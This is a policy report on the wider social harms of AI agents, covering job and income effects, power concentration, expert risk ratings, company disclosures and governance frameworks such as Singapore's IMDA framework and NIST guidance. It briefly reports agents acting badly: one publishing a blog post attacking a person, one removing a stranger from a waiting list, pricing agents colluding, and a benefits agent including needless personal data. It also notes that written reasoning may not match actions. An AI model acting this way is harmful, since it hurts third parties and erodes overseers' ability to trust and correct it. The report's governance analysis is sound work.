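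*Labor market impacts of AI*, a March 2026 Anthropic study by Massenkoff and McCrory, used an American household survey and measured exposure to AI partly by how people used Claude. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations fell by about 14%, but this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells the technology being studied, though the finding about young workers does not favor the company.

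Employers report little change overall. *Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026 by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

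Danish records also show almost no effect from AI chatbots. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

These results can all be true. Suppose young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce. A 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of a percent, which most studies of the whole economy could not detect. Employers may also stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, so unemployment among existing workers would not rise.

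The studies provide little evidence about today's agents because their data mostly cover a period when people used AI as a chatbot or for help with single tasks. They therefore cannot rule out larger effects from agents that complete whole projects. They also provide no evidence that AI is close to replacing nearly all human work, which the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires.

### Who receives the savings?

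Whether job losses from agents concentrate income depends partly on competition. Suppose a company replaces 100 clerks, each paid 40,000 euros a year, with agents that cost 1 million euros a year in total, saving 3 million. If many competitors use the same agents, customers will probably get most of the savings through lower prices. If the company has few competitors, its owners can keep more. If only one supplier sells an agent good enough for the job, that supplier can raise its price and take much of the 3 million.

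The clerks' wages supported 100 households, whereas a few people may own most of the company or its supplier. Income would then become more concentrated unless the clerks found similar jobs or the government taxed and redistributed the gains. Bales notes that the effect on wages could be especially dramatic if AI and robots could replace all human labour at a competitive cost. With partial automation, some workers may become more productive and earn more. The employment studies measure jobs, hours or pay, but not who received the savings, so they cannot show whether AI has concentrated income.

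### Unequal access to capable agents

Agents could increase inequality even if nobody lost a job. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that if agents are better at obtaining things such as concert tickets and mortgages, and richer people use them more, existing inequalities could grow.

Suppose 100 people want 10 flats, so each has a one in ten chance. Twenty of them then get agents that apply within seconds of a flat being advertised, which raises their chance to one in two and leaves the other 80 with none. If everyone gets the same agent, the chance returns to one in ten, but they all have to pay for an agent. Anyone who can afford a faster one then gains an advantage, so free basic agents would not remove this kind of inequality.

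Agents could also help people profit from risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and costs $750 for tails. Many people would refuse a single toss because they could lose $750. Over 100 tosses, the average profit is $12,500 and the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. Someone whose agent can find and manage 100 small, independent investments can therefore accept risks that would be reckless in a single large investment. They also need enough money to survive a run of losses, which gives wealthy people a further advantage.

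When a good is not scarce, an agent can help one person without harming others, as when it helps a tenant challenge an unfair charge. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Inequality could fall if poorer users gained more from this help than richer ones, who already have it. That depends on the price and quality of the agents, and on whether people can get online. Neither paper measures how access to agents has affected inequality.

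### Could agents spread power more widely?

Online platforms already have considerable power over their users, so a fair assessment has to compare agents with the status quo. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents acting for users could weaken the platforms. Much of a platform's power comes from how inconvenient it is to leave. A user stays with a shop because it has her address and order history, and scrolls through its advertisements because comparing ten other shops would take all evening. An agent could compare the shops in minutes, move her information and ignore the advertisements.

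Agents could also help people act together. A bank that wrongly charges a million customers 5 euros each can expect most of them not to complain. If their agents noticed the charge and found that other customers had been charged too, they could file complaints together or help customers move to another bank. Customers could then use bargaining power that they already have in theory but rarely have the time to exercise.

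To make this possible, Pattison and colleagues propose that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent. Agents should disclose what they are doing and for whom, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. A platform could restrict an agent only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means. Under these principles, Amazon could require Muse to identify itself, but could not block it merely because of lost advertising.

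A user's agent usually runs on another company's model. If shoppers leave Amazon's search page for an agent made by Meta or OpenAI, that company becomes the gatekeeper and may have reasons to favour certain sellers. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that keeping agents aligned with their users remains a central challenge. Users gain power only if they can choose between agents and switch easily.

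Models that anyone can download give users a more realistic choice between agents. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable models trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. A provider therefore could not keep users for long merely by having a better model. If a provider of closed models began to favour its advertisers, another company could offer an agent built on a downloadable model that was almost as good.

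This is strong evidence against the assumption that a few companies will control all capable agents, but the comparison leaves out models that companies have not released. Three months may also matter more in a contest over military power than in shopping. Anyone offering a rival agent still needs computing power and customers, and a downloadable model does not help them if Amazon blocks every outside agent.

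Cheap, widely available models could even speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If every employer can afford a capable agent, no single AI company dominates, but workers in general may lose bargaining power faster.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should give up to AI. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once cars drive more safely than they do.

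Mills also cited earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives objected to a handover but did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

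Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want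 to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

The stated positions of Amodei, Altman and Wang are closer than the argument suggests. All three reject letting AI rule society, and their companies build products that automate more and more work. They compete for customers and political support, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car journey but less clear for public decisions. An agent that assesses one application for disability benefits has completed a task. But if a government lets it assess every application and officials almost never overrule it, the agent decides in practice who gets the money, even though parliament still writes the rules.

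## Which of these harms do experts and companies take most seriously?

Nobody can yet measure how likely AI is to concentrate power or cause other large social harms, so researchers have asked experts for estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from the MIT repository. For *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers checked which of those risks 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. The experts ranked power centralisation among the most severe risks, but none of the companies mentioned it.

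### How the experts made their estimates

The first study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the group's answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw how the others had answered and could change their own ratings. The answers were anonymous, which lets people respond to a good argument without deferring to whoever made it. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

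Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Severe harm included 100 or more deaths, financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion, or an authoritarian takeover.

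The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the business-as-usual estimates for the eight risks closest to the harms agents could cause.

| Risk | What it covers | Experts who claimed expertise | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
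| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False information | AI that spreads false claims unintentionally | 71 | 52% |
| Power centralisation | Power and benefits going to those who control AI | 80 | 50% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Lost jobs, worse jobs and wider income gaps | 66 | 47% |
| Loss of privacy | AI that leaks or infers personal information | 106 | 44% |
| Discrimination | Unequal treatment of people or groups | 100 | 39% |
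| Loss of human agency | People handing over key decisions or losing control of them | 127 | 36% |
| Fraud and manipulation | People using AI to cheat, impersonate or manipulate others | 93 | 36% |
| Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems | 109 | 34% |

The average estimated chance of catastrophic harm alone was 18% for power centralisation and 13% for false information. The researchers also numbered the five severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and calculated an average severity for each risk. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, chances of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 produce an average of 2.55.

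Three of the 24 risks shared the highest average, 3.49: AI with dangerous capabilities, races between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation came fourth at 3.47 and false information fifth at 3.44. These differences are too small to establish an order among the five.

Precautions lowered the estimates for every risk. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 17% to 7% for competitive races, but only from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. With precautions, the estimate for inequality and unemployment was also 11%. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not change who owns it, and one expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

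### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated seven groups on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. It rated users and "affected stakeholders", a group similar to what this report calls third parties, as the most vulnerable, typically at 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. It rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable, usually at 2.

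Experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations). Companies that deploy AI also scored highly for some risks, such as multi-agent risks, where they averaged 4.7, the same as developers of general-purpose models. This makes sense because deployers decide which agents work together. Affected stakeholders typically scored 2 or 3.

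One panellist disagreed, arguing that users should bear more responsibility than developers for discrimination, just as people who commit crimes with knives are more to blame than the knives' manufacturers. This dispute is about who ought to act, so better data would not settle it. Saeri and colleagues contrast it with disagreement about vulnerability, which evidence could in principle resolve.

The gap between the people who suffer harm and those expected to prevent it is common in other industries. Airline passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash, but they rely on engineers and regulators to prevent it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that other industries bridge this gap with enforcement, liability and compulsory standards, but that these mechanisms are new or missing for AI.

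### How far to trust the numbers

These percentages are averages of the panel's estimates, not rates at which harm occurs. An average of 18% could mean that everyone said 18%, or that a quarter of the panel said 60% and the rest said 4%. Experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were, and power centralisation was among the risks with more disagreement, since there is no historical base rate to start from.

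Specialists in a risk also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records do. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but that range is wide enough to make an estimate of 18% consistent with one of about 2%.

The probabilities for individual risks also can't simply be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because one disaster could count under several headings. A biological weapon designed with AI, for instance, would fit both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The study did not include a question about the overall chance of catastrophe.

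The severity scale gives very different harms the same rating. A leak of more than a million people's data counts as severe, while discrimination counts as severe only if it involves systemic oppression or conditions like apartheid. This could make privacy look worse than discrimination even if experts were equally worried about both. Experts could also use different criteria to rate the same harm. One panellist put the yearly cost of unintentional bias at over $2 billion, which is severe on the financial scale even if the bias doesn't meet the threshold for severe discrimination.

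The severity scale has ten areas, including deaths, money, rights and democratic norms, but none for lost skills or emotional dependence. That may help explain why overreliance on AI ranked only 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation ranked high by severity and second among those worries, chosen by 23.5% of the panel, so its high severity rating does not come only from specialists worrying about their own subject.

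The panel was not a random sample of experts either. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend three rounds answering questions about its dangers. About 79% of panelists whose region is known were from Europe or North America, and only two were from Africa.

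The survey's largest limitation here is that the experts rated all AI, not agents alone. Their ratings therefore also cover harms such as a chatbot inventing a medical fact or a simple scoring program discriminating. Multi-agent risk is the category most specific to agents, and only two of the other 22 risks with published estimates scored lower. One panellist still worried that if 100 or 200 agents on different continents were linked, "no one would know what was going on", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The survey also ended before the attack on Shambaugh and the Medicare breach, so the same experts might answer differently now.

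The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages, though only in broad terms. It shows that people who study AI risks take power centralisation at least as seriously as familiar problems such as fraud, but it doesn't establish an 18% chance of a catastrophe of this kind.

### What large companies acknowledge

The company study covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. They searched for 165 terms related to AI and its risks, and a language model sorted the passages they found. A human reviewer then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

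A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response. In a test on 500 passages, human coders often disagreed about whether a passage acknowledged any risk, and the model's labels matched theirs at least as closely as theirs matched one another's.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way. The estimate is higher because the smaller companies acknowledged AI risks much less often. The figures imply that about 65 of the 100 companies drawn at random from the other 900 acknowledged none. Each of those 65 represents nine companies, so the estimated total is 32 + (9 × 65), or 617 out of 1,000.

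Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements among the top 100: discrimination (41% of companies), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%) and the devaluation of human creativity (25%). The table shows the same eight risks as before.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies that acknowledged it | Estimate for the largest 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
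| Fraud and manipulation | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0.1% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0.0% |

Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts judged their sector more vulnerable to it, but they still failed to do so in 77% of cases where experts judged the sector extremely vulnerable.

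Only one of the 100 largest companies acknowledged multi-agent risks, although 96 of them deploy AI and experts consider deployers highly responsible for these risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals. The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because it covers only companies that were publicly listed when the researchers drew it.

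A company's acknowledgement of a risk may have little to do with harm to society. PepsiCo's annual report is counted as acknowledging weapons and cyberattacks because it warns that AI could help attackers create malware, but it raises this because of the danger to PepsiCo itself. The acknowledgement from SAP, a German software company, is about harm to people outside the company. It describes how hiring software could repeat past discrimination against applicants.

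### Why silence does not prove inaction

A company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage. The study contains some evidence of this for the 100 largest companies, 71 of which described precautions related to AI while only 68 acknowledged a specific risk. At least three companies therefore described precautions without naming any risk these might reduce.

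Companies use annual reports to tell investors what could reduce profits, and power centralisation might increase the profits of a company that controls a leading model. Such a company might also worry that competition authorities would quote any admission in its report. The omission of power centralisation is therefore weak evidence that executives have never thought about it, and better evidence that companies have little reason to discuss harms to other people.

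The researchers may also have missed documents. They emailed 178 of the companies in June 2026 to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied. Most of the documents were from 2025 or earlier, and companies may have written more about agents since then.

A company can also acknowledge a risk without acting on it. A bank, for example, can copy a standard sentence about bias into its annual report without testing its lending software. Companies rarely linked their precautions to particular risks, so outsiders usually couldn't tell whether a precaution addressed the risk the company had named. Checking whether companies act would require interviews, inspections or incident records.

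### Are the structural harms of agents still theoretical?

Both studies are consistent with the view of Stein, who counted agents' tools, that the structural risks were still mostly theoretical in early 2026. The experts made forecasts, and a 50% chance of severe harm by 2030 doesn't mean that any such harm has happened yet. The company documents show what companies chose to write, not whether the harms have occurred.

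A harm can be theoretical and still be likely, and a gradual concentration of power might be hard to reverse by the time the evidence was clear. The experts' worry may therefore justify watching for this harm now, even though their worry does not show that it has begun.

Evidence from agents in real use could change Stein's assessment. If hundreds of lenders ran their agents on one model and rejected more applicants the day after its developer updated it, while lenders using other models did not, the update would probably be the cause. That would show that one company can change decisions across a whole market, even by accident. Researchers could test for collusion between agents in real markets by checking whether prices rise more when two competing sellers both adopt agents than when only one does. If agents became common and careful studies found no such effects, the experts' estimates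 would look too high.

Another Delphi study could ask about agents separately and include questions with checkable answers. For example, experts could estimate the chance that one developer's models will make more than half of a country's consumer lending decisions by 2030. In 2030, researchers could see whose estimates were accurate and give more weight to those experts' answers to the questions that nobody can check.

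## Which of these harms are governance frameworks for agents designed to address?

Governance frameworks for agents, most of which are voluntary, mainly advise organisations on how to limit what an agent can do, supervise it and respond when it fails. They cover mistakes, security breaches and unclear duties fairly thoroughly. Fewer cover manipulation or false information, and they offer almost nothing on the concentration of power, which experts rank among the most severe risks of AI.

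### Singapore's framework

One of the most detailed frameworks is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The government launched the first version in January 2026, and version 1.5 followed in May, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, describes the framework as guidance for organisations that build agents in-house or buy them from others.

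IMDA lists five types of harm. An agent can take an erroneous action, such as booking a medical appointment for the wrong date, or an unauthorised one, such as skipping a required approval. It can act in a biased or unfair way when it chooses suppliers, pays out grants or helps with hiring. It can cause a data breach by exposing or altering sensitive information. It can disrupt connected systems, for example by deleting a company's working code or flooding another system with requests. IMDA attributes all five to agents malfunctioning, although attackers can also cause some of them.

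Version 1.5 added risks from groups of agents. One is agent sprawl, in which an organisation creates so many agents that it loses track of them. Others are miscoordination, conflict, collusion and behaviour that nobody could predict from testing each agent alone. In IMDA's example of conflict, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks large refunds to protect revenue. In its example of collusion, rival companies' pricing agents watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones.

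To reduce these risks, IMDA suggests making agents communicate in fixed formats, limiting the memory they share, and testing the agents together. These measures work best inside one organisation. A shop can rarely test its pricing agent against its rival's, and IMDA offers no specific measure against collusion between companies. It acknowledges that outcomes are harder to test and anticipate when agents interact across organisations.

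The advice has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions. An organisation should assess and limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and tests, and give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

### How it would apply to a recruitment assistant

Suppose an employer wants an agent to read job applications, rank the applicants, arrange interviews and send rejections. The employer would first have to decide which of these tasks to give the agent. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for the next 30% and does not handle the riskiest 10%.

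By the same reasoning, the recruitment assistant could schedule interviews by itself, because a recruiter can easily reschedule them. It could suggest a shortlist but not finalize it, and draft rejections but not send them.

The employer would also give the assistant only the access its task requires, which is called the principle of least privilege. The assistant could open applications for this vacancy but not the medical records of existing staff. IMDA prefers blocking access in software to telling the agent not to look, because an agent may ignore or lose track of an instruction.

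People would approve the important steps. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, says its customers' recruiters and hiring managers decide on the shortlist and the final selection. They see the agent's scores and its reasons for the ranking, and X0PA trains them to notice when the agent may have misread an unusual career. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long each review takes. This could reveal a recruiter who is probably not checking the rankings, such as one who approves 300 in an hour and changes none.

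The system would log which files the assistant opened, which tools it used and what it recommended. The assistant would have its own digital identity, linked to a responsible person or department, so that an investigator could tell its actions from a recruiter's. But the logs might not show why the assistant ranked a candidate low. Workday's Recruiter Agent gives an explanation with each recommendation, yet IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

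Workday also gives users factsheets about what its agents can do, such as compare candidates with a job's requirements, and what they cannot do, such as make hiring decisions. IMDA recommends telling people when they are interacting with an agent and giving them a human contact in case they are unhappy with a decision.

That advice would help an applicant who exchanges messages with the scheduling agent. An applicant whom the agent only ranks is not a user, and the framework has no specific advice about informing her. The applicants suing Workday are in a similar situation. Workday's account in the framework covers agents it uses internally and does not mention the lawsuit.

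The framework is also weaker on unfair hiring than its list of harms suggests. IMDA proposes testing whether an agent completes its task, follows the organisation's rules, uses its tools correctly and handles errors. None of these tests compares how the agent treats different groups, such as older and younger applicants. IMDA says that existing principles, including fairness, still apply to agents, so an employer could add such a comparison.

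### When harm to people becomes a business risk

IMDA recognises that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks through which new staff normally learn. It discusses this under "tradecraft and business continuity" and warns that staff may no longer know how to carry out critical processes when an agent fails. It recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving people enough training and practice to keep them.

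Suppose a company replaces eight of its ten payroll clerks with an agent, then has the remaining two run the payroll by hand twice a year. This protects the company against a breakdown, but it doesn't help the eight clerks or the beginners the company would once have hired. The advice also doesn't cover customers, such as a traveller who forgets how to compare fares because a company's agent always does it for her.

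The same problem affects how organisations decide what level of risk to accept. IMDA says that some risk will always remain and that each organisation should judge whether it is tolerable. But the people making that judgement may not be the ones the agent would harm.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 1,000 of them are well qualified. If the assistant wrongly discards 300 of the 1,000, the employer still has 700 good candidates and loses almost nothing, but the 300 lose a fair chance at a job. The employer could count their loss when it assesses the risk, but the framework doesn't require it to.

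### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. It adapts a general risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to agents and is meant for developers, policymakers and regulators as well as deployers. As described in PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), it covers more social harms than Singapore's framework.

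The profile recommends monitoring conversations between agents and users for signs of manipulation. It also recommends limiting agents' human-like features, which can make users trust an agent too much and tell it more about themselves. It suggests using other AI systems to detect discrimination by monitoring an agent's actions for patterns of bias. It also recommends limiting agents' ability to publish on outside platforms and requiring a person to approve anything they send to the public.

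That last measure might have prevented the blog post attacking Shambaugh, but only if the agent's operator had chosen to follow it.

The Berkeley researchers also warn that differences in the availability and quality of agents could create new kinds of inequality. PPC Land reports no measure for reducing them.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts the profile's account of the risks but argues that the profile's checkpoints may come after an agent has made the important decisions. The commentary's author promotes a different set of controls.

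### NIST's work on agents

NIST has concentrated on security, identity and the ability of agents to work with other systems. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) helps industry develop voluntary standards, supports shared protocols, and funds or carries out research. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) explains that businesses that lack confidence in agents may adopt them more slowly. NIST's aims also include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

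The initiative began by asking for comments on agent security and on identity and authorisation. Identity was still a focus in October, when NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

Better systems for identifying agents could help third parties. A hotel clerk who received forty strange reservations could find out whose agent had made them, and Shambaugh might have learned who was responsible for the attack on him. But this would work only if agents showed their identity to outsiders, not just to the company that runs them.

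In October 2026, NIST paid more attention to the concerns of third parties in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include creating a channel for reports from affected outsiders, coordinating with those outsiders after an incident and notifying the government. These practices address failures like OpenAI's slow reporting of the Medicare breach.

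The agencies define an incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's rules or controls and that nobody instructed the agent to take. Harm to strangers would therefore not count as an incident if the agent was doing what its operator wanted. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed.

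### Ten principles from an international meeting

At the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in Singapore in May 2026, experts from companies, universities and government institutes discussed how to manage agents. They later set out ten principles, including least privilege, traceable identity, reliable records, a way to interrupt an agent and human oversight. They also divided up the work of applying them. To enforce least privilege, for example, the agent's developer should limit permissions to the current task, the deployer should decide which further actions need approval, and the cloud company should provide an isolated place for the agent to run.

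Some of this advice had already appeared in OpenAI's 2023 paper on practices for governing agents, which argued that agents should be barred from some actions and need explicit human approval for others. The experts in Singapore added more detail about groups of agents, including how errors spread and build up between them.

In their list of hazards, the people an agent affects appear only once, in a warning that its reasoning can be opaque to them as well as to its operators and users. The suggested remedies are tools for tracing and monitoring the agent's work. These would help an operator understand a decision, but a job applicant the agent ranked low would still depend on the employer for an explanation.

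### What each framework covers

In the table, "measure" means a framework recommends or plans something specific against a harm, and "named" means it only mentions the harm. The numbers refer to sections of IMDA's framework. The Berkeley entries rely on PPC Land's account of the profile, so the profile itself may contain more. The NIST entries cover its standards initiative but not the later advice on incidents.

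| Harm | IMDA | Berkeley profile, from PPC Land | NIST's initiative | Experts' ten principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation of users | Absent; says only that human-like design may influence people who oversee agents (2.2.2) | Measure: monitor conversations for signs of it | Absent | Absent |
| Over-reliance and lost skills | Measure: training in the core skills of each job (2.4.3) | Measure: monitor use and limit human-like features | Absent | Measure: design reviews to counter automation bias |
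| Unfair decisions about people | Measure: human approval of high-stakes decisions (2.2.2) | Measure: AI systems that look for patterns of bias | Absent | Absent |
| Data leaks and intrusion | Measure: least privilege (2.1.2) | Measure: least privilege | Measure: security evaluations | Measure: permissions limited to the task |
| Unclear responsibility | Measure: divide duties among teams and in contracts (2.2.1) | Measure: separate duties for developers, vendors, buyers and users | Measure: research on agent identity | Measure: identifiers and records of delegation |
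| False information and lost public trust | Absent | Measure: human approval before publication | Absent; seeks public trust in agents themselves | Absent |
| Failures among many agents | Measure within an organisation: joint testing (2.3.2). Named between companies: collusion on prices (1.2.3) | Measure: limit what agents can share | Named: secure interactions between agents | Measure: model how errors spread |
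| Concentration of power and income | Absent | Named: inequality from unequal access to agents | Absent | Absent |

A measure in the table may protect only some of the people at risk. For instance, IMDA's advice on responsibility helps an employer and its software supplier agree on their duties, but does not give a rejected applicant a right to compensation.

### Why diffuse harms fall outside

These documents mostly give organisations guidance on agents that malfunction or are misused or hacked. In each case, the organisation can identify something that went wrong and has a reason to prevent it. But diffuse harm can arise when nothing has gone wrong from the organisation's point of view.

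In the earlier example, 100,000 travellers each have an agent that holds five refundable hotel rooms. If a single booking company ran all the agents and followed IMDA's advice, they would still hold 500,000 rooms for 100,000 trips. Each agent would have permission only to make refundable reservations. Each traveller would have approved the plan and would know what the agent was doing, and the company would log every step. The agents would probably pass the company's tests, because they would follow its rules and get good prices.

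The choice of contributors may explain some of the gaps. IMDA thanks many companies, professional bodies, researchers and government agencies, but does not appear to thank a trade union or a consumers' association. It does thank Singapore's competition and consumer regulator, which has an interest in preventing collusion.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which compares frameworks for use in audits, found little coverage of agents outside a few documents from 2025 and 2026. Its own category for agents covers autonomous actions and failures among several agents, so it also starts from what agents do wrong.

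Frameworks for organisations can also miss individuals who run agents. Private individuals appear to have run both the agent that attacked Shambaugh and the one that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Both used OpenClaw. In separate advice on OpenClaw, IMDA warns against leaving such an agent unsupervised for long periods and recommends trying forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. This advice would have suited both operators, but IMDA published it in a case study for organisations.

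### Should a deployer's framework cover society-wide harms?

These gaps are arguably reasonable. A bank that uses an agent to assess loans cannot see whether four other banks use the same model, and it cannot make them change. A framework that tried to cover every effect of AI on society might also become so long and vague that companies would ignore it.

The experts in Singapore partly support this division of labour. They made society's resilience a separate research priority because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough on their own. Companies may still contribute to resilience, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends an existing assessment framework to agentic AI.

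The argument is convincing for the concentration of power. No deployer can decide how many companies build advanced models, and a deployer that gained power from its agents would have little reason to limit itself. The argument is less convincing for manipulation, because a deployer writes the agent's instructions and can see its conversations. The Berkeley profile shows that a voluntary framework can include measures against manipulation without trying to solve every social problem.

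Deployers could also do more for third parties at little cost. An employer could tell every applicant that an agent will rank them and give them a way to challenge the result. A booking company could make its agents identify themselves in emails to hotels. Banks could tell their regulator which models assess loan applications, so the regulator could look for people whom every bank had rejected.

Voluntary advice is weakest where following it puts a company at a disadvantage. If the booking company limited each traveller to two rooms, its agents would hold 200,000 rooms instead of 500,000. But its customers might pay slightly more than those of a competitor without a limit, and some would switch. The company might support a limit that applied to all booking companies but refuse to adopt one alone. A framework could describe the problem, but solving it would probably take a binding rule or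 an agreement among competitors.

### Do the measures work, and do organisations follow them?

There is little independent evidence on either question. IMDA's case studies are mostly companies' own accounts, and their figures mainly measure savings. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs. Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires, reports cutting a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. These figures suggest that companies can use agents profitably with controls in place, but they do not show that the controls prevented any harm.

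Some of the framework's tests are more informative because they found faults. Google and Singaporean government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. The testers read its logged reasoning and found that it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed that it had to use all the information available. This is evidence that realistic tests and detailed logs can reveal a privacy problem. IMDA suggests that more specific instructions could help, but does not report whether they did.

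The evidence on human approval is less encouraging. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the hidden faults in an agent's work. Monitoring reviewers, as IMDA advises, could reveal that they are approving too quickly, but it might not make them better at finding faults. Singapore's government technology agency also found that frequent approvals burdened programmers, so it let them choose a setting in which agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking each time.

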